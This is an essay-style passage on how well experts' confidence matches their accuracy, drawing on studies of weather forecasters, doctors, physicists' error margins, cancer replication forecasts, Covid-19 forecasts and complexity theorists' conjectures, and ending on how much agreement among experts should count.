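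Hedging everything to the same degree does more damage, because it hides which judgments are more certain. A dermatologist might be 99% sure that one patient's mole is harmless and 60% sure about another's. If she tells both that it's probably fine but nobody can be certain, neither learns that the second mole needs a biopsy and the first does not.

Outside a scoring rule, underestimating a risk can do more harm than overestimating it. Telling a patient that a dangerous mole is safe seems worse than alarming someone with a harmless one. But that is a reason to act on small risks rather than exaggerate them. A doctor can recommend a biopsy at a 5% chance of cancer without pretending that the chance is 40%. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of rain to spare people a soaking also misleads the roofer who loses a day's pay by staying at home.

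Skilled people sometimes understate what they know. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked clinical psychologists, trainees and undergraduates to judge from personality tests whether hospital patients had come for psychiatric or medical reasons. On the easy cases they were right 87% of the time and only 83% confident. Hu et al. (2025) found that strong learners were worse than others at monitoring their own learning, and associate this with "expert underconfidence".

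### Doctors and pneumonia

Doctors also have long training and see many cases, but their stated probabilities have matched outcomes much less closely than forecasters' have. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead 2009, first published in 1981) recorded doctors' estimates as they treated patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic, and found that they overestimated the probability of the disease. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a famous comparison from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, but when doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it.

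The doctors' estimates still contained information, which people who cite the 15% figure often leave out. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors responded to differences in how much each symptom revealed and appeared to account properly for how common pneumonia was. So their numbers were far too high, but probably still higher for patients who were more likely to have pneumonia. The doctors also had a reason to err upwards, since a missed pneumonia can kill and an unnecessary X-ray rarely does much harm. That may excuse ordering the X-ray, but a patient who hears "90%" will still be badly misinformed.

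Part of the trouble may be how doctors use reassuring evidence. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead also reported, in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, that doctors misused normal findings in patients with a bad cough. They suggested that people find it hard to reason about absent symptoms, and that patients talk about what is wrong rather than what is fine.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave practitioners written cases and asked how likely disease was before and after a test. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* gives these figures for attending physicians, senior doctors who have finished their training.

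| Case | Attending physicians' estimate | Estimate from research evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

The mammogram figure is surprising but follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the test detects 4 of them but also flags 70 healthy women. Only 4 of the 74 women with a positive result, about 5%, have cancer. Expertise did help, since attending physicians came closer to the evidence than junior doctors and nurse practitioners, but their estimates were still wrong by a factor of five or more.

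Doctors don't always overestimate the chance of disease, however. When another group of doctors estimated the chance of coronary artery disease in patients with chest pain, they guessed too high for patients at low risk and too low for patients at high risk. Overconfidence would have made their estimates too extreme, but these were too close to the middle.

### Easy cases and hard ones

A doctor's confidence is most useful to a patient if it falls when the doctor is more likely to be wrong. Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does by giving 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly but 6% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference a patient could hardly have noticed. Physicians may be more accurate in practice, where they can examine patients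 and consult colleagues, but that difference is less likely to explain why their confidence changed so little.

Data from doctors who judged the same images twice are more encouraging. In one data set, 102 radiologists judged up to 109 mammograms, then judged them again three to nine months later, and typically changed their diagnosis in about one case in five. In another, 13 physicians judged 300 images of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and changed their diagnosis in about one case in eight. In both sets, follow-up had established the correct answers. Doctors were less confident about images their colleagues disagreed about, although nobody had told them which images those were. They were also more likely to reverse a diagnosis if they had been unsure of it the first time.

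A simple model shows why a doctor's confidence and consistency can track her accuracy. Suppose she considers three signs in an image and follows the majority. If each sign has an 80% chance of pointing to the right diagnosis, she will be right about 90% of the time and have about a 19% chance of contradicting herself on a second viewing. If each sign is right only half the time, she will contradict herself half the time. She will also be less confident, because her confidence reflects how far the signs agree.

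Now suppose the image is misleading, and each sign has only a 20% chance of pointing to the right diagnosis. She will be right about 10% of the time, but the signs will agree with one another as often as in the first case, so she will be just as confident and consistent. Her colleagues will mostly agree with her too. The mammogram data fit this prediction, since the radiologists' confidence rose with their agreement even on images that most of them got wrong.

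So a doctor's confidence reflects how clearly the evidence seems to point one way. More confident diagnoses are more likely to be right as long as misleading cases are in the minority, as they were in both data sets. When a doctor gave two conflicting diagnoses of the same image, choosing the one she was more confident in worked better than choosing at random.

### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

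The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they found that they agreed on most points. They argued that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. Her surroundings must be regular enough for the signs she notices to predict what happens next, and she must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

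An environment can be regular without being certain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but its odds are stable, so a good player can learn them. Rain is similar, and a forecaster who gives it a 30% chance claims to know the odds but not the outcome. Long-range politics isn't regular enough to meet the first condition, and it probably fails the second too, because the results arrive years later and people can argue about what they mean.

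The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings "kind" or "wicked" depending on how well people can learn from experience in them. *Vox Peritorum* (Grüning and Krueger, 2022) explains that in a kind setting, feedback is quick and accurate, and people learn under conditions similar to those in which they later make judgments. In these settings, confidence tracks accuracy. In a wicked setting, feedback is noisy, late or hard to obtain, and confidence no longer shows who is right. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave many of them the disease, and each new case made him more confident in his predictions.

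A doctor treating coughs may get little reliable feedback on her diagnoses. If she prescribes antibiotics for pneumonia and the patient recovers, the recovery seems to confirm the diagnosis, although most people with a cough get better anyway. If the patient doesn't recover, he may go to another doctor, and the first doctor may never hear about it.

The same professional can work in both kinds of setting. When 56 paediatricians at different stages of training predicted the results of chest X-rays and throat cultures, those with more training were better calibrated on the X-rays and better at using them to tell sick children from healthy ones. Their predictions of throat cultures did not improve consistently with training. This may be because X-ray results often come back while the child is still there, whereas a culture takes a day or more, but differences in how visible the two illnesses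 are could also explain it.

Even weather forecasters struggled when Murphy and Winkler changed the question. In the winter of 1972–73 they asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The chance for the whole area can never be lower than the chance at any one gauge, and it should be higher unless any rain in the area is sure to reach the likeliest gauge. On 770 occasions, the forecasters gave a higher figure for the area than for the likeliest gauge only 26 times, the same figure 685 times, and an impossible lower figure 59 times. Winter rain tends to be widespread, so the two chances may often have been close, but the impossible answers show that forecasters were confused by a question only slightly different from the one they answered every day. A good record therefore justifies confidence only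 on the kind of question it covers.

### Feedback and hurt pride

In Oskamp's experiment, the undergraduates judged the same 200 patients again after he divided them into two groups. He taught one group four simple rules for reading the tests, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while its confidence stayed at 78%. He showed the other group its calibration after every 50 cases and discussed how to improve it. That group's confidence fell from 78% to 74%, closer to its accuracy, which stayed at 68%. So accuracy and confidence can each change without the other. The 21 experienced clinical psychologists in the study were overconfident too.

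People who think of themselves as experts may respond badly to being told they were wrong. According to *Expertise as a Liability?*, a Rutgers press release about six studies, researchers asked baseball fans to predict the results of pitches and investors to judge videos of start-up companies. The comparison groups were people who knew little about baseball and college students. At first the experts made overly precise predictions less often than the novices, 16.3% of the time compared with 22.4%. After the researchers told participants they had been wrong, the experts' rate rose to 27.1% and the novices' fell to 13.2%.

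Finance chiefs behaved similarly outside the laboratory. When the stock market had done worse than they had projected, the chance that their next prediction would be too precise rose by 26%. The researchers think that criticism threatens experts' self-image, and they found that writing a short paragraph about one's values beforehand reduced the effect. Baseball fans are experts only in a loose sense, and the criticism came from an experimenter rather than from a patient or the weather, so the experiments may not tell us much about surgeons. But they suggest that how feedback is given matters as well as how quickly it comes.

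### Surer when right, and sometimes surer when wrong

In 2024 the psychologists Han and Dunning tested whether experts know the limits of their knowledge. They compared specialists and non-specialists in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. According to Dinerstein (2024), in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, they identified the specialists by title or degree and found the non-specialists online. Everyone answered factual questions about the field, including true-or-false questions, and said how sure they were of each answer. One false statement was that the air had warmed by about 3.1 °C in the past hundred years, which is far too high. Another, which many trained researchers believe, was that a statistical result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real effect, has a 3% chance of being true.

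The specialists knew more than the non-specialists, were less overconfident on average, and were more confident in their correct answers. But on the questions they got wrong, the John Templeton Foundation reports, the specialists were at least as confident as the non-specialists. A likely reason is that a layperson who gets a statistics question wrong is often guessing and knows it, while a specialist who gets it wrong has usually learned a mistaken rule. Han and Dunning also point to exams, which reward correct answers and often don't penalise confident mistakes.

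The specialists may seem less overconfident partly because the same quiz is easier for them. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Dinerstein writes that when Han and Dunning corrected for difficulty, the specialists were no longer better calibrated than the public and were more overconfident. Measuring expertise by years of experience instead of titles made no difference.

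Even so, a specialist who sounds sure may be more likely to be right than someone else who does. In the invented example below, a specialist and a layperson each answer 100 questions and mark some of their answers "sure".

| | Specialist | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 55 |
| Right answers marked "sure" | 72 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong answers marked "sure" | 10 | 15 |
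| **Share of wrong answers marked "sure"** | 50% | 33% |
| **Share of "sure" answers that were right** | 88% | 57% |

Specialists are more likely than non-specialists to be sure when they are wrong, as Han and Dunning found. But listeners don't know which answers are wrong. They need to know how often a sure answer is right, and specialists' sure answers are right far more often. The finding matters more to specialists, because feeling sure won't help them find their own mistakes.

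People can work on a subject and still be poor judges of how well they understand it. Fischer, Schütte and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts*, showed three graphs from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report to 58 people at the 2016 UN climate conference and to 82 mathematics students. The attendees included diplomats, academics and campaigners, and many were people a newspaper might quote on climate policy. They answered 33% of the questions correctly and the students 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy among the students, but hardly at all among the attendees. This was only a pilot study, with few questions and participants.

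### What a listener can't hear

The argument for confident experts doesn't help listeners decide whom to believe. They hear the same "90%" from a forecaster and a doctor, but the forecaster was right almost 90% of the time and the doctor about 15%.

Suppose that half of the experts who say "I'm 90% sure" are right 90% of the time, and the other half are right only 50% of the time. A listener who can't tell the two groups apart should treat such a claim as 70% likely to be true. He will therefore trust the well-calibrated experts 20 percentage points less than their accuracy warrants, and they can't fix this by sounding surer, because the overconfident experts can do the same.

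Other signs in the moment don't seem to help much. Grüning and Krueger reanalysed 6,270 answers, some from people asked about US state capitals and general knowledge and some from dermatologists judging skin lesions. From the averages they report, confidence was about 77% for correct answers and 71% for wrong ones. They proposed a second sign of expertise, being confident while expecting few others to give the same answer. But among people who gave the less popular answer, those who were right expected 52% of the others to agree with them and those who were wrong expected 55%, a difference too small for a patient to use.

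A record of past judgments is much better evidence, if it covers the same kind of question. Without one, a listener can still ask whether the expert's work meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A listener can reasonably take an anaesthetist's word that a patient is stable, because the monitors would soon show if she were wrong. An economist's forecast for the next decade deserves much less trust. CFA Institute (2024), a professional body for investors, notes that economists have stayed overconfident in their theories despite a long history of incorrect forecasts. A patient can also ask the doctor how often she has been right when she was this sure, and whether anyone has checked.

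## Scientists judging their own fields

Nobody scores scientists as routinely as the Weather Bureau scored its forecasters, but scientists often state how sure they are. Physicists attach error margins to their measurements, and researchers have asked biologists and epidemiologists for predictions whose outcomes are now known. These records show how well scientists judge their own uncertainty.

### What an error margin promises

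Physicists usually report a measurement as a best value and a margin, such as 100 ± 3. The margin is normally one standard deviation, or sigma. If the margin is right and errors follow the bell curve, the true value lies within one sigma of the reported value about 68% of the time, within two sigma 95% and within three sigma 99.7%. An error margin is therefore the same kind of claim as a 90% range for the length of the Nile.

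The true value is often unknown, but anyone can compare two measurements of the same thing. Their combined margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Measurements of 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 have a combined margin of 5, so their difference of 10 is two sigma. If the margins are right, about one pair in 22 should disagree by more than two sigma, and only about six pairs in ten million by more than five.

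Particle physicists don't claim a discovery until a result lies more than five sigma from what they would expect if there were no new effect. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) explains that they adopted this rule after later experiments failed to confirm earlier findings. Bailey compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, drawing on about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The table shows how often the paired measurements disagreed.

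| Kind of measurement | Disagree by over 2 sigma | Over 3 sigma | Over 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the margins are right | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

The margins described ordinary errors fairly well. Two measurements should disagree by more than one sigma 32% of the time, and in medicine and physics they did so 38% to 47% of the time. But large errors were much more common than the margins implied. Two measurements of a physical constant disagreed by more than five sigma about one time in 13, over 100,000 times as often as expected. Two sigma should cover 95% of disagreements, but covering that many took 3.5 sigma in medicine, 3.7 in particle physics and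 7.2 for the constants.

The likely reason is that physicists can miss systematic errors, which push every reading the same way. Taking more readings shrinks random errors, which scatter in both directions, but a physicist can allow for a systematic error only if she thinks of it. During the first five years of a particle collider near Geneva, its staff did not know that electric trains nearby were disturbing its magnets. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) recall in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* that Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three sigma because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air.

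The statistician W. J. Youden wrote in *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the error either had stated. He thought the stated errors were no better a guide to the real ones than the neatness of the laboratory. This seems too harsh, since in Bailey's figures most pairs of measurements in physics and medicine agreed within two sigma.

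More precise claims were not always better calibrated. Bailey divided measurements of how long radioactive nuclei last into those with margins of error above and below half a per cent. Relative to the stated margins, disagreements were nearly twice as large in the more precise group. Those measurements may still have been closer to the truth, because a measurement whose stated margin is half the size it should be can still be more accurate than one with a wider margin.

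Calibration also varied with the kind of question, as it did for the St. Louis rain forecasters. Six leading national laboratories rarely disagreed by many sigma when they measured physical standards such as length and mass. But when they measured chemicals, such as the mercury in a sample of salmon, they had about as many extreme disagreements as other laboratories.

### Seventeen kilometres a second

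Large disagreements were most common in the comparisons between laboratories, the ones in which nobody knew what answer to expect. In physics, Bailey found that measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published years apart. Physicists call this a bandwagon effect, and measurements of the speed of light are a good example.

In 1935 Pease and Pearson published a value for the speed of light based on almost 3,000 readings, from an experiment that Albert Michelson had designed and begun before his death. The table lists their result and later ones that Isaac describes in *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022). The last column compares each with today's value of 299,792.458 kilometres per second.

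| Source | Speed of light (km/s) | Distance from today's value |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 sigma |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 sigma |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 sigma |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 sigma |
| **Birge's recommended value, 1942** | **299,776 ± 4** | **4.1 sigma** |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 sigma |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 sigma |
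| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 sigma |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 sigma |

The three measurements from 1937 to 1941 were not badly wrong given their stated margins, but all of them were too low, like the 1935 result. Combining the four as if their errors were unrelated gives a margin of ±4.6, close to the ±4 that the physicist Raymond Birge recommended. If Birge's margin had been right, a miss as large as his would have happened about once in 25,000 times.

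Birge later worked out what had probably gone wrong. Six investigators using four different methods had produced eight results, which agreed with one another about twice as well as their margins of error predicted. Birge concluded that a new experiment usually gives poor answers at first, so the investigator looks for sources of error until the result comes close to the accepted value. Birge wrote, "Then he stops!" Such an investigator can be honest and the errors he corrects can be real, but he has no reason to keep looking for errors that would move the result away from the accepted value.

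Birge had also helped to narrow the margin by treating the more scattered 1935 readings as bad and calculating the ±6 from the rest. With all the readings included, the margin would have been ±13.3, and the result would have been only about 1.4 sigma from today's value.

Radar engineers were among the first to notice that the official speed of light was wrong. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and they found that the official speed put the aircraft in slightly the wrong place. They removed most of the discrepancy by using 299,787.6 kilometres per second instead. The American surveyor Carl Aslakson had a similar problem when he used radar to measure distances on the ground. He blamed everything else before working backwards to find the speed of light that would make the distances come out right. At the Army Map Service, Mary Jane Camplair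 had independently compared radar and map distances, and her correction implied almost the same speed.

For about 25 years, the range around the recommended speed of light left out today's value. In a study first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff found similar errors for Planck's constant, the charge and mass of the electron, and Avogadro's number. According to Isaac, the recommended ranges kept narrowing while the values often jumped outside the earlier ranges. Some physicists now use blind analysis, settling all their corrections before they see the final number. This removes the temptation that Birge described, but it can't reveal an error nobody has thought of.

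Even physicists, who are probably as careful about error as any scientists, give uncertainty ranges that are too narrow. But their mistakes were usually small. Birge's value for the speed of light was wrong by about one part in 18,000, so a reader who doubted his margin of error could still have trusted the first four digits.

### Cancer researchers and replication

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer experts to predict the results of six repeated experiments. A separate team, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, was about to repeat experiments from well-known papers, and these were the first six that involved tumours in mice. The experts received the original result and the plan for repeating it, then gave two probabilities: that the new result would also be statistically significant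 in the same direction, and that the effect would be at least as large as the original.

On average, the experts gave the replications a 75% chance of a significant result and a 50% chance of an effect as large as the original. Five of the replications had reported results when Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts, and none succeeded on either measure.

On the 0-to-1 Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25, the experts scored 0.55 on significance and 0.26 on the size of the effect. On significance, they did much worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

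Specialist knowledge didn't help. Benjamin and colleagues had found their experts through papers related to the six studies, so they could compare each expert's forecasts about work close to their own with the same expert's forecasts about other work. In their own area, 63% of forecasts were 75% or higher, compared with 51% for other work, and forecasts of 25% or lower were rarer. The average score on significance, where lower is better, was 0.61 in their own area and 0.52 for other work. That difference was on the border of what chance could explain, so specialists seem to have been no better and perhaps slightly worse.

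Experts who were more confident in their forecasts of significance tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.36 between confidence and Brier score (a higher score is worse). This looks like good evidence that the most confident experts are the least accurate.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because all five replications failed, so lower forecasts always scored better. Someone who said 75% every time would have scored 0.56, but the same forecasts would have scored 0.06 if all five had succeeded. The correlation therefore mostly shows that confident experts were more optimistic about these studies. The test couldn't measure resolution, because there were no successful replications for experts to distinguish from the failures.

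Benjamin and colleagues report that economists' forecasts of which laboratory experiments would replicate were significantly correlated with the results, but psychologists' forecasts about experiments in their own field were not. A prediction market, in which people bet on the outcomes, did better than the psychologists but worse than the economists.

The cancer researchers could have improved their forecasts by looking up a base rate, the share of similar studies that had replicated before. Scientists at the drug company Amgen had failed to reproduce 89% of the cancer studies they tried. An expert who relied on that figure alone and gave every study an 11% chance would have scored 0.01. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that experts thought too much about the details of each experiment and too little about how such experiments usually turn out.

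The experts may have been right about the biology but wrong about how hard it is in practice to repeat somebody else's experiment. Critics argued that the project's fixed plans kept it from adjusting when something went wrong, and reviewers judged two of the replications uninterpretable. But the experts had the plans when they made their forecasts, and if the plans were poor, the experts don't seem to have noticed. Journalists widely reported that two of the five studies had confirmed the underlying claim, although those replications had failed on both measures.

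Only about 6% of the invited experts took part. The researchers also compared some of them with 58 graduate students and postdoctoral trainees. The experts did better on significance, averaging 0.43 against the trainees' 0.51 (lower is better), while the trainees did slightly better on effect size. The trainees were about as confident (76%) as the experts (77%).

### The first year of Covid-19

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople in April 2020. They counted epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and virologists as experts because journalists were asking such people for predictions. Everyone estimated what four quantities would be at the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of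 containing the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts' ranges that caught it | Laypeople's ranges that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

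A well-calibrated person's ranges would include three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges included 1.82 and the laypeople's 0.49. Some laypeople had found the instructions hard to follow, so Recchia and colleagues also looked at the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. Their ranges included 0.68.

The experts were therefore clearly both overconfident and better than everyone else. Someone who dismissed them as overconfident and trusted a numerate friend instead would have swapped ranges that contained the truth 45% of the time for ranges that contained it 17% of the time. It would have been better to accept the expert's estimate and widen the range around it.

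Recchia and colleagues also pooled each group's ranges into one distribution and scored it by a method that penalises both width and error. The experts' pooled forecast scored better than the numerate laypeople's on all four questions.

The experts' advantage may be slightly exaggerated, because only the number of deaths came from a direct count. The other three outcomes depended on estimates of the death rate that a team at Imperial College London published in October 2020. Experts who thought about the disease as the Imperial team did would have come closer to those figures even if the figures were wrong. On deaths, the experts' median prediction was only somewhat better than the numerate laypeople's (30,000 against 25,000), and both were less than half the true number.

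The four questions were also all about one epidemic. Anyone who misjudged how many people would catch the virus that autumn would probably have been wrong about both infections and deaths, so four misses are not four independent pieces of evidence of overconfidence. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and few of them may have been advising the government, so the results are a better guide to epidemiologists' posts on Twitter than to official advice.

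### Betting on unproved conjectures

Mathematicians can be sure of a theorem once they have a proof. Before that, they rely on judgment like everyone else, and a few have expressed that judgment in numbers.

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require. Its central question is whether P equals NP. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

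The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his field three times on whether P = NP. In *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, he reports that 61% of respondents believed P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the people he knew had thought seriously about the problem, the 2019 figure was 99%. According to the blog post *Guess Which Way* (2024), confidence in P ≠ NP has been increasing.

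The change across the 2002, 2012 and 2019 polls on whether P ≠ NP was mostly that fewer people declined to answer. In 2002, 22% of respondents said they didn't know. By 2012 almost nobody said so, and in 2019 the online form offered only "yes" or "no". Among those who picked a side, the share for P ≠ NP was 87%, 91% and 88% in the three polls. The polls also didn't ask how sure anyone was, so the 2019 result doesn't mean that each respondent was 88% sure that P ≠ NP.

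The serious students of the problem expressed more confidence on some questions than on others. Nearly all of them (98%) thought that algorithms using random numbers have no great advantage over ones that don't, and they were confident in that answer. They were not confident about whether a computer can quickly factor large numbers, with 62% saying no and 31% yes. People with good resolution would answer this way, but nobody can check the answers until someone proves them right or wrong.

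One such belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has now been settled. It concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, and each condition offers up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any combination of values satisfies the whole list. Checking every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers had gradually reduced this to about 1.3ⁿ, or roughly 250 billion steps for 100 variables.

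According to the hypothesis, such improvements have a limit. There is some number greater than 1 such that every method needs at least that number to the power *n* steps on the hardest lists. The strong version concerns conditions with more alternatives. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, describes a known method that needs about 1.87ⁿ steps when each condition has ten alternatives and about 1.99ⁿ when it has a hundred. If the strong version were true, every method would slow down in this way, and for long enough conditions none would be much better than checking every combination.

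Many theorists believed the hypothesis, and the evidence was mainly that nobody had beaten the bound. There was also some indirect support. *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, pointed out that the two hypotheses had consequences for cryptography, data structures and the speed of many everyday algorithms. A surprisingly fast algorithm for one of those other problems would therefore have refuted the hypothesis, but none turned up.

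Gasarch's polls never included a question about the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its strong version. In 2019 the complexity theorist Paul Beame suggested that the next poll should, because the field now had "a lot riding on" the strong version and he thought it plausible that P ≠ NP was true and the strong version false. The best record of a single expert's confidence is *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, in which Ryan Williams gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and the strong version 25%. He put P ≠ NP at 80%, which is low for the field, and warned that none of the numbers was rigorous.

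In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, including its strong version. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and one of its models had found the central algorithm without human input. The new method will beat any limit of the kind the hypothesis proposed, given long enough lists. This does not make P equal to NP, because a method can beat every such limit and still be too slow to count as quick.

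Williams's 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 and his 25% forecast a score of 0.06, for an average of 0.28. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% to both. A theorist who had been 95% sure of both would have scored 0.90. The two forecasts aren't separate tests, since the strong version can't be true unless the ordinary one is, but Williams was right to give them such different probabilities. He was also far from certain about a claim that many of his colleagues assumed in their papers.

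Suppose a theorist initially gave the hypothesis a 50% chance and thought that, if a faster method existed, people would have had a 60% chance of finding it by now. Decades of failure should then have raised her belief in the hypothesis to about 71%. To be 95% sure, she would have had to put the chance of finding such a method, if it existed, at about 95%. It's hard to see how anyone could have known that, because the failures showed only that the methods people had thought of didn't work.

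A month later, failed attempts turned out to have been evidence for the right answer. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine the same products, but the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts some of them. The subtractions allow a shortcut for the determinant, and nobody had found one for the permanent. A shortcut matters because a grid with 20 rows has more than two billion billion products.

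Experts expected VP ≠ VNP to be true. It means that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent of a grid of numbers with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The evidence for the two conjectures was similar, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis made a bolder claim. Under VP ≠ VNP, no method computes the permanent quickly. The hypothesis set an exponential lower bound on the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT in the worst case. If it had been true, P ≠ NP would have followed, but P ≠ NP could be true without it. A claim can't be more probable than one it implies, so theorists had reason to be less sure of the hypothesis than of P ≠ NP. Two conjectures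 are far too few to show how often experts in this field are right.

Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warns against the opposite mistake, too much scepticism. He agrees with Aaronson that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now have been declared a law of nature. He has a point, since a theorist who believed nothing without proof would have little idea which problems to work on. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason for theorists to be only slightly less sure of P ≠ NP, because the new method is still far too slow to show that P = NP.

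Experts can also agree on an answer and disagree about when anyone will prove it. In the 2019 poll, 55% of respondents who had studied P versus NP seriously expected a resolution before 2100 and 45% expected it later. In November 2026 Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". In December 2026 Fortnow kept to an old prediction in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." Both believe that P ≠ NP, and both had seen the same series of results.

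### Reputation and test scores

When no one has scored the accuracy of scientists' past judgments, people tend to go by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues tested whether reputation predicts performance. They asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions, then had them answer those questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to how well people actually did. Burgman and colleagues recommended consulting broader groups, asking questions in a structured way and giving experts feedback.

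Reputation was a slightly better guide to accuracy in the cancer study. Benjamin and colleagues recorded each expert's h-index, which is 20 for a researcher with 20 papers cited at least 20 times each. Experts with a higher h-index tended to make better forecasts, but the correlation was only 0.15, so h-index accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. Scientists may admire a colleague for original ideas or a major discovery, neither of which requires knowing how likely the next experiment is to work.

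## How much agreement among experts should count

Agreement among experts can make a claim far more credible than any single expert could, but only if they would probably not have agreed had the claim been false. Many complexity theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but most relied on the same evidence, that nobody had found a faster method. A hundred such theorists therefore told an outsider little more than one did.

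### Ten experts and one question

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, a listener multiplies the odds she gave the claim beforehand by this ratio to get the odds she should give it now.

Suppose ten experts answer a yes-or-no question, and a listener with no view on it starts at even odds. Each expert is right 70% of the time, and so is 70% likely to say yes if the answer is yes and 30% likely to say yes if it is no. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 7/3, or about 2.3. Each no multiplies them by 3/7, which cancels one yes.

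Nine of the experts say yes and one says no.

| How the nine reached their answer | Separate judgments for yes | Separate judgments for no | Odds that yes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 9 | 1 | (7/3)⁸, about 880 to 1 |
| Three groups of three, each sharing one source | 3 | 1 | (7/3)², about 5 to 1 |
| All nine followed one source | 1 | 1 | even |

A nine-to-one majority looks the same to a listener however the experts reached their answer. The number of experts who agree matters less than the number of separate routes by which they got there. Likewise, fifty articles attacking a theory should count about as much as one if they all repeat the same miscalculation.

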